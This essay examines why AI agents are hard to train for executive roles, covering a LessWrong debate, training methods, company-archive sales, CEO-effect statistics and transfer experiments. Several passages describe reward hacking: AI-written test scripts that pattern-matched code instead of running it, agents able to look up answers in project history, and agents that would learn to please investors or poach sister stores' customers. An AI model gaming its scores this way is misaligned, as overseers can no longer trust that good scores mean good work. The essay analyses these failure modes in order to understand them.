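# Training AI agents for executive roles without demonstrations or simulators

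## What the problem is and which routes have been proposed

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money, choosing each one based on what has happened so far. An agent in an executive role would run a company or a large part of one for several years, setting its strategy, hiring, dividing up the budget and dealing with rivals. Developers build agents from large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. They improve these agents mainly by showing the model recorded examples of people doing the work, or by letting it practice where a computer can score each attempt soon after it ends. Executive work offers few such examples and little such practice, because executives don't record most of their reasoning, their decisions can take years to show results, and no program reproduces a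 firm with its staff, customers and competitors.

AI safety writers Steven Byrnes and Roger Dearnaley argued over this gap on the forum LessWrong in 2025, during a broader discussion of alignment. Dearnaley's *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025) proposed that inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue only the goal its trainers intended, might now count as solved. (Dearnaley later called the title intentionally provocative, in the discussion of *Claude is now alignment pretrained*.) The post recommended teaching good conduct through examples in the training text and no longer using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its attempts, for alignment, because a learner will exploit any flaw in its scores. Byrnes asked what would follow if reinforcement learning turned out to be the only way to make powerful systems. His example was an AI that thinks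 up an innovative business, founds the company and brings it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help.

Dearnaley replied by imagining a transcript of everything a successful founder thought, said, wrote and did over several years. Each funding round, jump in sales or good hire would provide a score for reinforcement learning, though Dearnaley conceded that this would be too little to train on by itself. A model could also learn to predict the transcript, with the founder's unwise or unethical moments labeled as such.

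Byrnes doubted that this would produce an AI able to do the whole job alone. He added that such transcripts do not and cannot exist, because founders have too many thoughts to write down and mostly do not think in English. He had already pointed out that, by definition, records of earlier businesses do not cover an innovative one. Yet Jeff Bezos founded Amazon, his first company, without training on such a dataset, so there must be another way to learn the job.

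Dearnaley conceded that the transcripts were impractical to gather, though it might be possible to obtain a chief executive's emails, diary and meeting records. Reinforcement learning would need an accurate simulation of a startup with its employees, customers, competitors and outside events, which he also thought impractical. He suggested that developers might first train an AI to advise chief executives and use it to gather the data for an autonomous successor. Alternatively, they might train an AI on easier tasks until it was capable enough to outperform a human chief executive without specific training for the role.

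These forum comments reported no experiment, but the two men agreed about which inputs are missing even though they disagreed about whether reinforcement learning is necessary. How the two kinds of training work where they work well helps explain why those inputs matter so much.

### Learning from examples and learning from practice

*The Best Way to Align an LLM* lists three ways to train a language model: pretraining on a very large body of text, fine-tuning on a smaller and more selective one, and reinforcement learning. Pretraining and basic fine-tuning both work by imitation. The model predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the internal numbers that determine its behavior) to make the true continuation more probable. For an agent, the most useful text is demonstration data, which are records of a person doing the job that are detailed enough for a model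 to imitate. Dearnaley's rule of thumb is that a model trained on examples that are 99% good and 1% bad will behave well about 99% of the time, at least in situations like those in the examples.

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to score higher. If the model tries the same task eight times and succeeds twice, training makes the steps it took in the two successes more likely. A reward that depends only on the eventual result, such as whether a program works or a company made a profit, is called an outcome reward.

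If π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, imitation raises the sum of log π(a | s) over recorded pairs of situation and action. The recorded actions come from a person, so the model learns nothing about actions that person never took. Reinforcement learning instead raises the expected value of the reward R over the model's own attempts. The model can therefore discover actions no person has recorded, but only if something responds to its actions and scores them. Where the real setting is too slow or expensive for this, developers use a simulator, a program that responds to an agent's actions as the real setting would.

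Coding suits both methods unusually well. Programmers fix faults in public software by submitting a "pull request", a proposed change to the code that often links to a description of the problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Universe* that one pull request can contain everything needed for training: a description of the task, an expert's solution, and tests that can score other attempts. The team, mostly at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, collected about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and kept roughly a million that had tests and a clear problem statement. They turned these and some others into 807,693 runnable tasks from more than 52,000 projects, which they used for both further training on text and reinforcement learning.

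Coding tasks can be scored mechanically. *SERA* (2026) describes the standard benchmark for coding agents, which counts a task as solved if the tests that used to fail now pass and those that used to pass still do. Chen and colleagues accept a scoring script only if it fails on the faulty version of the software and succeeds on the repaired one, and their system can switch the software between the two versions at will.

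Even here, the scores need checking. Some of the scripts that AI models wrote for *SWE-Universe* searched the code for an expected phrase instead of running the program. Claude Opus 4.5 produced scripts that told the two versions apart in 85% of trials, but the figure drops to about 78% when such scripts are excluded. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding model, describes deleting each project's history before training so that the agent cannot look up the answer. An agent that scores well by means its designers did not intend is said to be reward hacking.

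Developers can use tasks like these to train models on a very large scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a reinforcement learning run of more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, or about 40 per second. Scores were still rising with more computing power when the run ended.

### What an executive role lacks

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says that an environment for practice must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one (quoted in Willison, 2025). A company meets none of these conditions, and it also lacks demonstration data.

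A firm that has dismissed half its engineers cannot undo the decision, because competitors have seen it and the best engineers have found other jobs. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the firm had kept them. A chief executive likewise decides on a given merger or factory only once, in circumstances that will not recur. A coding agent, by contrast, can restart from the same faulty program as often as its trainers like, and thousands of copies of a program can run in parallel.

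Results also come late. This delay is usually called the horizon, meaning the number of steps, or the length of time, between a decision and the result used to judge it. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 conversation with the podcast host Daniel Filan, the AI researcher Richard Ngo expected AI to outdo people at a wide range of tasks lasting five minutes, an hour or perhaps a day before it could handle those that take six months or a year, such as starting a company. Ngo guessed that each tenfold increase in length would be about as hard as the last. If so, agents could come to handle long tasks through further progress of a familiar sort, but anyone who wanted to train them on the results of a five-year strategy would still have to wait for those results.

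When results do arrive, they are hard to interpret. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that AI learns best on tasks that are easy to check. Two of its conditions for such tasks are that the check closely tracks a solution's real quality and that many solutions to one problem are easy to rank. Profit meets neither condition well. A poor decision can make money in a booming market, and a company tries only one solution to each problem, so there is nothing to rank it against. The milestones in Dearnaley's imagined transcript would shorten the wait, but a funding round shows that investors believed in the company, and an agent rewarded at funding rounds learns to persuade investors, whether or not the business is sound.

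Written records also leave out much of an executive's reasoning. Emails and minutes may show that an executive closed a plant, but they seldom show the options the executive rejected or the doubt about a colleague's figures that settled the matter. A model trained to imitate such records would learn what executives announce but miss much of how they decide.

The shortage is worse for some executive decisions than for others. An online retailer that changes a price sees the effect on sales within days and can show different prices to different customers, which comes close to meeting Karpathy's conditions. Choosing a successor or entering a new country is far from meeting them. An agent could therefore learn much of an executive's work by ordinary methods and still be untrained in the decisions companies most need a chief executive to make.

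Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguished a task-based approach, in which developers optimize a system for each task, from a generalization-based approach, in which a system uses what it learned elsewhere to take on new tasks with little or no specific training. He gave the chief executive as an example of a role that the task-based approach would struggle to reach. Setting direction, hiring and giving speeches all depend on the state of the company and the world around it, which he thought virtually impossible to simulate in enough variety, and there are very few chief executives to learn from by the standards of reinforcement learning. Ngo allowed that an enormous effort might train an AI for the role directly, but he expected systems that generalize to get there first.

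The distinction has since blurred in practice. Reflection's Beam learned from general text and then practiced on software, mathematics, web search and a category called professional knowledge work, so it is a generalist with a great deal of task-specific training. The distinction still matters for the executive role, where developers can either find a substitute for the missing training data or do without it.

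### The proposed routes

Dearnaley suggested two of the routes. A third comes from researchers who have built simulated companies, even though these are crude, and a fourth from Byrnes's view of what human founders do that language models cannot. The routes can be combined. For example, a model might train on many tasks, practice in a simulated firm and then work as an advisor.

One proposed route relies on transfer, meaning better performance on a task the model was not trained on. Developers train the model on tasks that have plentiful examples or can be scored quickly. This is Ngo's generalization-based approach, and it requires no input from executives. It works only if skill at work that a computer can check carries over to work that it cannot, which would be hard for a developer to know before trying the model in the role.

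*Substitute simulators.* Researchers can build a simplified simulation of a startup, even though an accurate one may be out of reach. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has an agent manage employees and choose contracts in a simulated startup for one year. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) extends the run to 500 days and adds pricing, marketing and budgeting. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight companies run by AI agents into one market, so that rivals react. All three teams built their simulators to test existing models. In principle, a simulator that can score an agent could also be used to train one, but conduct that works in the simulated market might not work in a real one.

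One proposed route is to use the AI system first as an advisor, which recommends while a person decides and acts, and to give it autonomy later. When executives tell the advisor what they want and why they reject a proposal, they put into words some of the reasoning that otherwise goes unrecorded. This partly answers Byrnes's objection that founders cannot write down their thoughts, since the advisor needs only the thoughts that come up in conversation. The other shortages remain, because results still take years and the company still cannot go back and try the advice it rejected.

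*A new method that learns on the job.* The agent would learn from its own experience in the role, as a founder does. This is usually called continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current systems lack this ability. A language model starts each conversation with the same weights and has no information about earlier ones unless someone gives it notes.

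Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues that no amount of demonstration data can fill this gap. He imagines a language-model-style network trained to imitate a second network as it learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The second network improves because its weights change at every step. The imitator's weights are fixed once training ends, so it would have to reproduce all those changes in its temporary working state, which Byrnes considers hopeless. A language model can therefore imitate a person as they are today, or as they will be after a month of study, but it cannot reproduce the learning in between in a way that would extend to years of work in a field missing from its training data. Applied to the exchange of 2025, the argument implies that even a perfect transcript from a founder would not be enough, because it partly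 records a person learning to do the job. Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually invent an algorithm that keeps changing a model's weights as it works.

One commenter objected that a model can write notes to itself and that reinforcement learning over longer tasks can teach it to write good ones. Byrnes answered that notes help only a reader who already has the concepts in them. He predicted that a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed would make no progress with a textbook on the subject, however long it took notes, but nobody has run that experiment. Another commenter cited February 2026 work by Sakana AI on generating weight updates directly from documents, but Byrnes did not accept this as continual learning in his sense.

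For a company, which side of the dispute is right depends on what an executive has to learn on the job. Much of this is information that can be kept in notes, such as which supplier is unreliable or what the board will tolerate. But if running a company well also requires ideas that no earlier text contains, as Byrnes's example of an innovative business assumes, his argument applies fully. An agent that could learn in his sense would need neither a transcript nor a simulator, but it would make its beginner's mistakes in a working company.

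## How much existing records and results can teach

All four routes rest on the assumption that nobody can train an executive agent on companies' existing records and results. That assumption is worth checking, because executives leave emails, calendars and minutes that might serve as demonstrations, and every firm produces yearly results that might serve as an outcome reward. AI developers have begun to pay millions of dollars for company archives.

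### What executives leave in writing

Email is the closest thing to a running record of the job, because every message has a time and a recipient. But executives do most of their work by talking. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School had the assistants of 27 chief executives log how their bosses spent their time, in 15-minute units, day and night, for 13 weeks, BloombergQuint reported. Face-to-face contact took up 61% of working time, electronic communication 24%, and phone calls and written correspondence the other 15%, according to CEO Update. A complete archive of email and chat would cover only about a quarter of the working week.

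The part of an executive's work that records miss may also be the more instructive part. In an interview for IESE's *Time check* (2019), Nohria advised executives to leave some hours unscheduled to walk the halls or check on a colleague who seemed unhappy after a meeting. He called email the worst use of such time. A calendar shows the meeting and who attended it, but not the visit afterward.

Other records have different gaps. Board minutes omit most of the argument, partly because lawyers often draft them with a future lawsuit in mind. Public filings give audited results and announce acquisitions, but executives choose which reasons to give investors. Memoirs contain private reasoning, but the author reconstructs it years later, knowing the outcome, and publishers prefer executives who succeeded.

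Business-school cases look most like training examples. A typical case describes a manager's dilemma, supplies the figures and sets out the options, often stopping just before the decision. But the case writer has already selected the relevant facts, which an executive would have to do without help. Most cases, memoirs and filings are also published, so language models have probably learned much of what they can from them during pretraining.

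### What careful recording adds

Economists have tried to record executives' work more systematically. Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, collected one-week diaries from 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries. Their staff phoned each executive or a personal assistant each morning to ask about the day's plan, and again each evening to ask what had happened. They logged 42,233 activities, about 38 per executive. For each activity, they noted its type, whether the executive had planned it, how many people took part, and those people's functions, such as finance or marketing.

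This produced 4,253 distinct combinations, too many to compare directly, so the team used an algorithm to find activities that tend to occur together. It found two patterns. Executives they called "managers" spent more time on plant visits and one-to-one meetings with production staff or suppliers. "Leaders" spent more time with other top executives and in meetings that brought several functions together. Each executive received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely their week resembled the leader pattern. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 7% more sales, after accounting for the firm's labor and capital.

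So even a coarse record that leaves out what people said contains information related to performance. It is less clear whether an agent could use it. A model that imitated these diaries would learn to call a long, planned meeting with the heads of finance and marketing, but it would not learn what to say there.

An agent trained on existing records might also copy the wrong executives. Sadun (2023) warns in *CEOs and Firm Performance* that the link between leaders and sales need not be causal, since better firms may hire more leaders. Performance before an appointment did not predict which type a firm would hire, and productivity rose only afterward, which both count against that explanation. Yet the data best fit a model in which some firms need leaders, others need managers, and about 17% have the wrong type. An agent that learned the leader pattern from the most productive firms would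 do harm in a firm that needed a manager.

### The trade in company archives

The best-known purchase involves Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google bid $10 million for its internal records, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17, Smalley reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (2026). The archive holds about 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. It also includes 20.6 million shared documents and payroll and pricing models, according to court filings cited in Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026). Huxiu's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026), a Chinese report on the auction, also lists calendars, financial databases and project files. These records are close to the emails, diary and meeting records that Dearnaley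 thought a developer might obtain.

However, very little of it comes from executives. Spirit had about 17,000 employees when it closed. If its ten most senior people each wrote ten times as many messages as the average employee, they would have written about 0.6% of the total. That could still be more than three million messages, but they would all concern one company on its way to bankruptcy.

The privacy terms remove more information, because Google agreed to exclude health data and disciplinary records, among other things, and to strip out details that identify people. Those protections are reasonable for staff who never agreed to the sale, but they can hide context that executives use, such as whether a forecast comes from a finance director who is always too hopeful. A model could learn to account for this only if the cleaned data kept one substitute name for each person throughout.

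Smaller deals have become routine. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, has handled more than 150 sales through a data marketplace it opened in April, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the magazine's reporting. One founder received about $25,000 for his code and expected roughly $15,000 more for files and messages. Protege, another broker, has handled at least $100 million in data deals this year, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to 财联社's Chinese news report *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026).

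The same report gives an example of what buyers want. A support ticket records that an employee cannot log in, engineers discuss the cause in a chat channel, an email gives the solution, and the code archive shows the repair. Together, these records make a nearly complete lesson, with a problem, some reasoning and a result within days. Few executive decisions leave such a full record. For example, a plan to enter a new market may start in a conversation over dinner, with the announcement as its only written trace.

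Archives from companies that shut down also overrepresent failure. A model trained to imitate them would learn habits that preceded a collapse, whether or not those habits caused it. Developers could label the bad decisions as warnings, as Dearnaley suggested for unwise moments in a founder's transcript, but they would first have to know which decisions were bad.

Successful companies are harder to buy from. Brokers have offered working businesses $350,000 to $1.8 million in pitches that WIRED reviewed, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The head of the software startup Warmly, which was about to join a larger firm, refused up to $300,000 from the data company Mercor for chat logs, files and meeting transcripts. Even a willing seller may be unable to hand over its data. The chat service Slack has blocked other software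 firms from searching or storing messages even when customers permit it, as McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data*. A company with rivals also has a strong reason to keep its strategy discussions out of any sale.

Newsroom America notes that nobody has published a test of how much these archives improve an agent compared with other training data. The prices show that developers expect some benefit, most likely for office work done by logging in to software.

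### How much of a company's results its chief executive explains

Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations if the reward is informative enough. Profit is informative about an executive's decisions only to the extent that those decisions determine it, and management researchers have debated for decades how much they do.

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers who moved from one firm to another. If a firm invests or borrows differently after a manager arrives, and the new pattern matches that of the manager's previous firm, the manager is a likely cause. Bertrand and Schoar found such personal styles in a wide range of corporate decisions. Managers' styles were related to their firms' performance, and managers associated with better performance earned more.

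Other researchers estimate the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in many firms' yearly return on assets (profit as a percentage of what the firm owns) that is associated with who was in charge. This share excludes variation associated with the calendar year, the industry or the firm. Most estimates are near 15%.

Markus Fitza argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014) that much of the measured CEO effect is luck. A chief executive who serves four years will have a better or worse average than the firm's norm by chance alone, and the standard method attributes the whole difference to the executive. Fitza tested this by replacing every firm's results with random numbers while keeping the same firms and executives. The true CEO effect in such data is zero, but the method still produced an effect of 13.3%, compared with 17.7% in the real data.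 He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could be distinguished from chance. He explained in Fierce Healthcare's *The 'CEO effect' overblown, researcher says* that tenures are too short for good and bad luck to cancel out.

*Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) repeated the exercise and found a CEO effect of 11.0% in random data. The sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms, so the method could adjust 2,228 extra averages to fit 20,348 yearly results. This explains the figure, since 2,228 divided by 20,348 is about 11%. A standard correction for the number of adjustable quantities reduces the CEO effect to zero in the random data but leaves 13.0% in the real data. The paper also used a multilevel model, which treats executives as nested within firms and firms within industries, and found an effect of 0.1% in the random data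 and about 22% in the real data.

Their reply refutes the simplest version of Fitza's argument, but luck in business is not independent from one year to the next. A lucky contract or a rival's scandal can raise profits for several years, and luck that lasts for a CEO's whole tenure looks just like skill. Fitza (2017) answered in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that, under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is "almost indistinguishable" from luck, whichever method is used. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) had already found a much larger effect with another technique in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, and Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) broadly confirmed their result with a larger sample in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*.

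The dispute remains open, but even Quigley and Graffin's estimate of 22% leaves more than three-quarters of the variation in yearly results to other causes, so an agent rewarded on profit would be rewarded mostly for things it didn't cause. The percentage describes differences among the people companies actually hired, so it does not limit what an AI could achieve. An agent much better or worse than any of them would have a more noticeable effect on results.

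### How many company-years a comparison takes

Before a developer can reward the better of two ways of managing, the developer has to find out which is better. Suppose one group of firms follows each way, and their average yearly results differ by d standard deviations. Each group's average is uncertain, with a variance of 1/n for n independent yearly results, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 2/n. A test at the usual 5% significance level requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting d equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

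n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For d = 0.1, this comes to about 1,570 firm-years in each group. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number required.

In Quigley and Graffin's sample, return on assets had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points after they dropped the most extreme 1% at each end, and the average was 4.6%. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is therefore about 0.8 points, or a sixth of a typical firm's profit. A board would be very pleased with that improvement, but it would be too small to detect in one company's accounts.

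| Difference d (standard deviations) | Difference in return on assets (percentage points) | Firm-years needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 6,280 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 393 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 7.6 | 16 |

These figures are optimistic because they count every year as independent evidence. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel estimates, industry, firm and chief executive together explain about 47% of the variation, so two years at the same firm under the same person have a correlation of about 0.47. If each firm contributes five years under one chief executive, the required number of firm-years is multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.47, or about 2.9, which brings it to about 4,550 per group, from about 910 firms. The two groups together would need nearly half as many firm-years as Quigley and Graffin collected from two decades of corporate accounts. The firms would also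 have to adopt their way of managing at random, which no real collection of firms has done.

All this would answer one question about two ways of managing, whereas training an agent involves a long series of such comparisons.

### Dividing one result among many decisions

A yearly result also doesn't show which decisions produced it. Working out how much each action contributed to a later reward is called credit assignment, and the simplest reinforcement learning methods do little of this. They subtract a typical result b from the actual result R and use the same number, R − b, to strengthen or weaken every action the agent took. After a good year, the agent becomes more likely to repeat both a clever acquisition and a foolish reorganization. This does little harm in coding, where the agent can make thousands of attempts and the foolish step turns up in failures as well as successes, but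 a company has only one attempt at each year.

At 38 activities a week, an executive in Bandiera and colleagues' study would do about 1,800 a year. Suppose one in six leads to a decision, giving 300 decisions a year, and that these decisions are independent, equally important and together account for the whole CEO effect. If v is the share of variation in results explained by the CEO and K is the number of decisions, each decision explains v/K of the variation. Detecting the benefit of making one decision a standard deviation better than usual then takes about 15.7 × K/v firm-years per group. That is roughly 21,000 firm-years if v is 22% and nearly 118,000 if v is 4%.

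Real decisions vary widely in their effects, and a bad merger can outweigh everything else a firm does in a year. Such a large effect is easier to see, but a firm may attempt only one merger in a decade.

A company's results depend partly on managers other than its chief executive. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle analyzed 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers from 2004 to 2017 and found that the other managers also had important, though smaller, effects. Results also partly reflect the decisions of earlier chief executives. In Bandiera and colleagues' data, a new chief executive took three years to make a difference, so an agent scored on its first two years would be scored largely on its predecessors' decisions.

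### Getting more signal, and the bias that comes with it

Developers can remove a little of the noise by scoring a company against its competitors. Calendar year and industry explain only about 6% of the variation in Quigley and Graffin's multilevel estimates, so subtracting them would reduce the data needed from 1,570 firm-years to about 1,470. It would also hide the choice of industry, which is one of an executive's most important choices. An agent that moved its company out of a declining industry would get no credit.

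Earlier indicators are more promising. Sales, customer complaints and staff resignations can be measured weekly or monthly, and a listed company's share price responds to major decisions within minutes. Because investors react to each announcement separately, share prices also give some evidence of which decisions helped. But rewarding an agent for a higher share price, like rewarding it for raising funds, rewards it for persuading investors. An agent can improve other quick measures in ways that hurt later results, such as raising this quarter's sales with discounts or this year's profit by cutting research. A developer could instead use past data to predict long-term results from several early indicators at once. But that data comes from companies whose executives were not trying to raise the predicted score, so the prediction may fail once an agent is trying to raise it.

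Smaller units offer many more results. A chain with 3,200 stores could randomly assign them to two ways of being managed and detect a difference of d = 0.1 in a single year. Bandiera and colleagues cite two studies, by Lazear, Shaw and Stanton and by Hoffman and Tadelis, which found that managers inside companies had effects about as large as those of chief executives. But stores affect one another. A store that wins customers from a sister store across town looks successful even though the chain gains nothing, and an agent rewarded store by store would learn to take customers this way. Scoring whole regions would account for this but leave fewer results to learn from.

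Store results also cannot teach an agent to make decisions that store managers never make, such as how much the chain borrows or who becomes its next chief executive. An agent trained on store results might become very good at running stores, but its developer would still have to rely on those skills transferring to head-office work.

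## Training on easier tasks and relying on transfer

A developer who relies on transfer trains a model on work that a computer can score, lengthens the tasks as the model improves, and eventually gives it the executive role. The developer hopes that a model that has learned to plan a large change to a program, and to notice when the plan is failing, will do the same when it has to close a factory. Developers already train models on longer tasks because customers pay for agents that can do them, so this approach can progress even if nobody wants an AI chief executive.

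An executive plans, delegates and makes judgment calls. Researchers have tested planning more than the other two, because a computer can check whether a plan worked in a small artificial setting. In the main experiments, they joined short tasks into long ones, trained a model on simulated office work, or added long tasks to pretraining.

### Chaining short tasks together

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems from grade-school arithmetic by feeding each answer into the next question. In one chain, a babysitter's pay determines the price of a wallet, and the sum still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small open model, with an outcome reward for the final answer. They used a curriculum, or gradual increase in difficulty, that started with single problems and added one at a time up to chains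 of five.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Before this training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its mistakes were independent, it would have solved 0.828², or about 69%, of the two-problem chains and 39% of the five-problem chains. It solved only 35% and under 4%, respectively. The model was also failing at something besides arithmetic, probably keeping track of earlier results, and practice on single problems hardly helped. An agent could likewise be good at every separate part of an executive's job and still do the whole job badly.

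Practice on the longest chains alone didn't help either, because the model almost never earned a reward. If a model gets each step right with probability q once the earlier steps are right, it completes H steps with probability q^H. At q = 0.8, it completes about one in three five-step tasks but only about one in 70,000 fifty-step tasks. A model learns almost nothing from a batch of attempts that all fail. In a simplified mathematical model analyzed by Motwani and colleagues, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with H if training uses full-length tasks from the start. With a curriculum, it grows only in proportion to H, because the model has nearly mastered the earlier steps before it meets a new one. Even with a curriculum, a model must get each step right about 98.6% of the time to finish half of all fifty-step tasks.

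Some of the skill transferred. On AIME 2024, a hard high-school mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single problems. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but accuracy on geometry fell from 3.7% to 2.6%. The model also solved 3.5% of six-problem chains and 2.2% of eight-problem chains, both longer than any it had trained on.

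The method would suit developers of executive agents, who can find plenty of short business tasks and hardly any long ones. But a chain lists its problems in order and each has one right answer, whereas executives spend much of their time deciding which problems to work on. Chaining also adds steps without adding delay. If a curriculum used real business tasks that grew from a week to a quarter to a year, each round of results at the last stage would take a full year.

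### Practicing on office work

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tests for transfer between two kinds of paid work. The team works at Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits if buyers believe that such data has broad effects.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights, on 363 non-programming tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. A program checked the files from each attempt against a list of criteria, and the model's reward was the share of criteria it met. Even with this partial credit, the original model so rarely got far enough to learn from its score that the researchers first had it imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6.

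On 40 office tasks kept out of training, the success rate rose from 10.0% (4 tasks) to 27.5% (11 tasks). On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes in realistic projects, it rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, a net gain of about 42 tasks out of 731. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split of 77 to 35 is very unlikely to arise by chance, but the team trained only one model once, and a second run might have turned out differently.

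To find out why training on office work would help with coding, Ritchie and colleagues compared attempts before and after training. In one office task, every course in a study plan had to be at second-year level. The original model noted this rule and ruled out a first-year statistics course, but later added the course while fixing an overloaded semester. The trained model followed the rule. In the software tasks, the trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added only about a quarter as many lines of code as before.

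Executives need these habits too. A manager who cancels a cheap software subscription to meet a savings target, without checking whether a more important system depends on it, makes the same sort of mistake as the model with the statistics course.

The cause of the improvement is less certain. Kimi K2.6 may have passed on its own working habits, including some it learned from code, and the team did not test the imitation stage separately or compare training on office work with an equal amount of software training. The gain was also much larger on office tasks, where success nearly tripled, than on software tasks, where it rose by a little over a quarter. Running a company is further from office work than coding is, because office work and coding both end in files that a computer can check, and neither requires the agent to hire people, delegate to them or win them over.

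### Adding long tasks to pretraining

A developer could also introduce long tasks earlier, during pretraining. Outsiders can't easily study this in commercial models because they don't know which long tasks appeared in the training text. Men, Jin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences avoided this problem in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) by training a model from scratch on an artificial world. The model had to combine materials into new items by following fixed recipes in alchemy, livestock farming and electronics settings. Short tasks took one to five steps, medium ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more.

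After training on short tasks alone, the model solved 93.12% of short tasks within eight tries, but only 0.83% of medium ones and no long ones. It had learned the recipes but not how to combine them. Adding 5% of the medium-length examples raised success on medium tasks to 51.88%. With all the short and medium examples and 5% of the long ones, the model solved only 11.46% of long tasks, but with half of the long ones it solved 78.54%.

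These figures count a task as solved if any of the eight tries succeeds, so they overstate how well an agent would do in a role that seldom allows a second try. The jump is nearly as large for single tries, whose average success rate on medium tasks rose from 0.39% to 45.13%. The rate rose unevenly with the share of medium-length examples used. Going from 5% to 50% of them raised it only to 48.65%, while using all of them raised it to 87.66%.

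So a few long examples may be enough to get a model started, but they have to be about as long as the target task. Even the full set of medium-length examples left success on long tasks at 2.71%. The equivalent for a five-year executive role would be a modest collection of good five-year records, which nobody has.

The examples also have to be good. When Men and colleagues mixed eight patterns of poor decision-making with four good ones, success on medium and long tasks fell almost to zero, because an early mistake spoiled the steps that followed. The model kept part of its ability on short tasks. Adding company archives to pretraining could cause the same problem, since they contain poor decisions that nobody has labeled.

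Two other results depend on features of the artificial world. A model that wrote out how each action would change the situation before acting did 45.8 percentage points better on long tasks than one that chose actions directly. Because the recipes were fixed, the model could learn those consequences exactly, but an executive has to guess how a rival will respond to a price cut. Training a model to copy a stronger model's choices step by step worked on a wider range of long tasks than reinforcement learning did, but it requires a teacher that can already do the job.

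### How far general models get on real work

The best general models allow a more direct test, because anyone can give them open-ended work and see how they do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

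A sixteenfold rise in about a year shows that general models can improve quickly at work that no program can grade. It is less clear how much of that improvement came from transfer, since developers may have trained their models on similar projects. Freelance projects are also easier than executive work in one respect, because the client has already decided what needs to be done.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which leaves more of those choices open. In its October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the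 work on every task if a person had submitted it.

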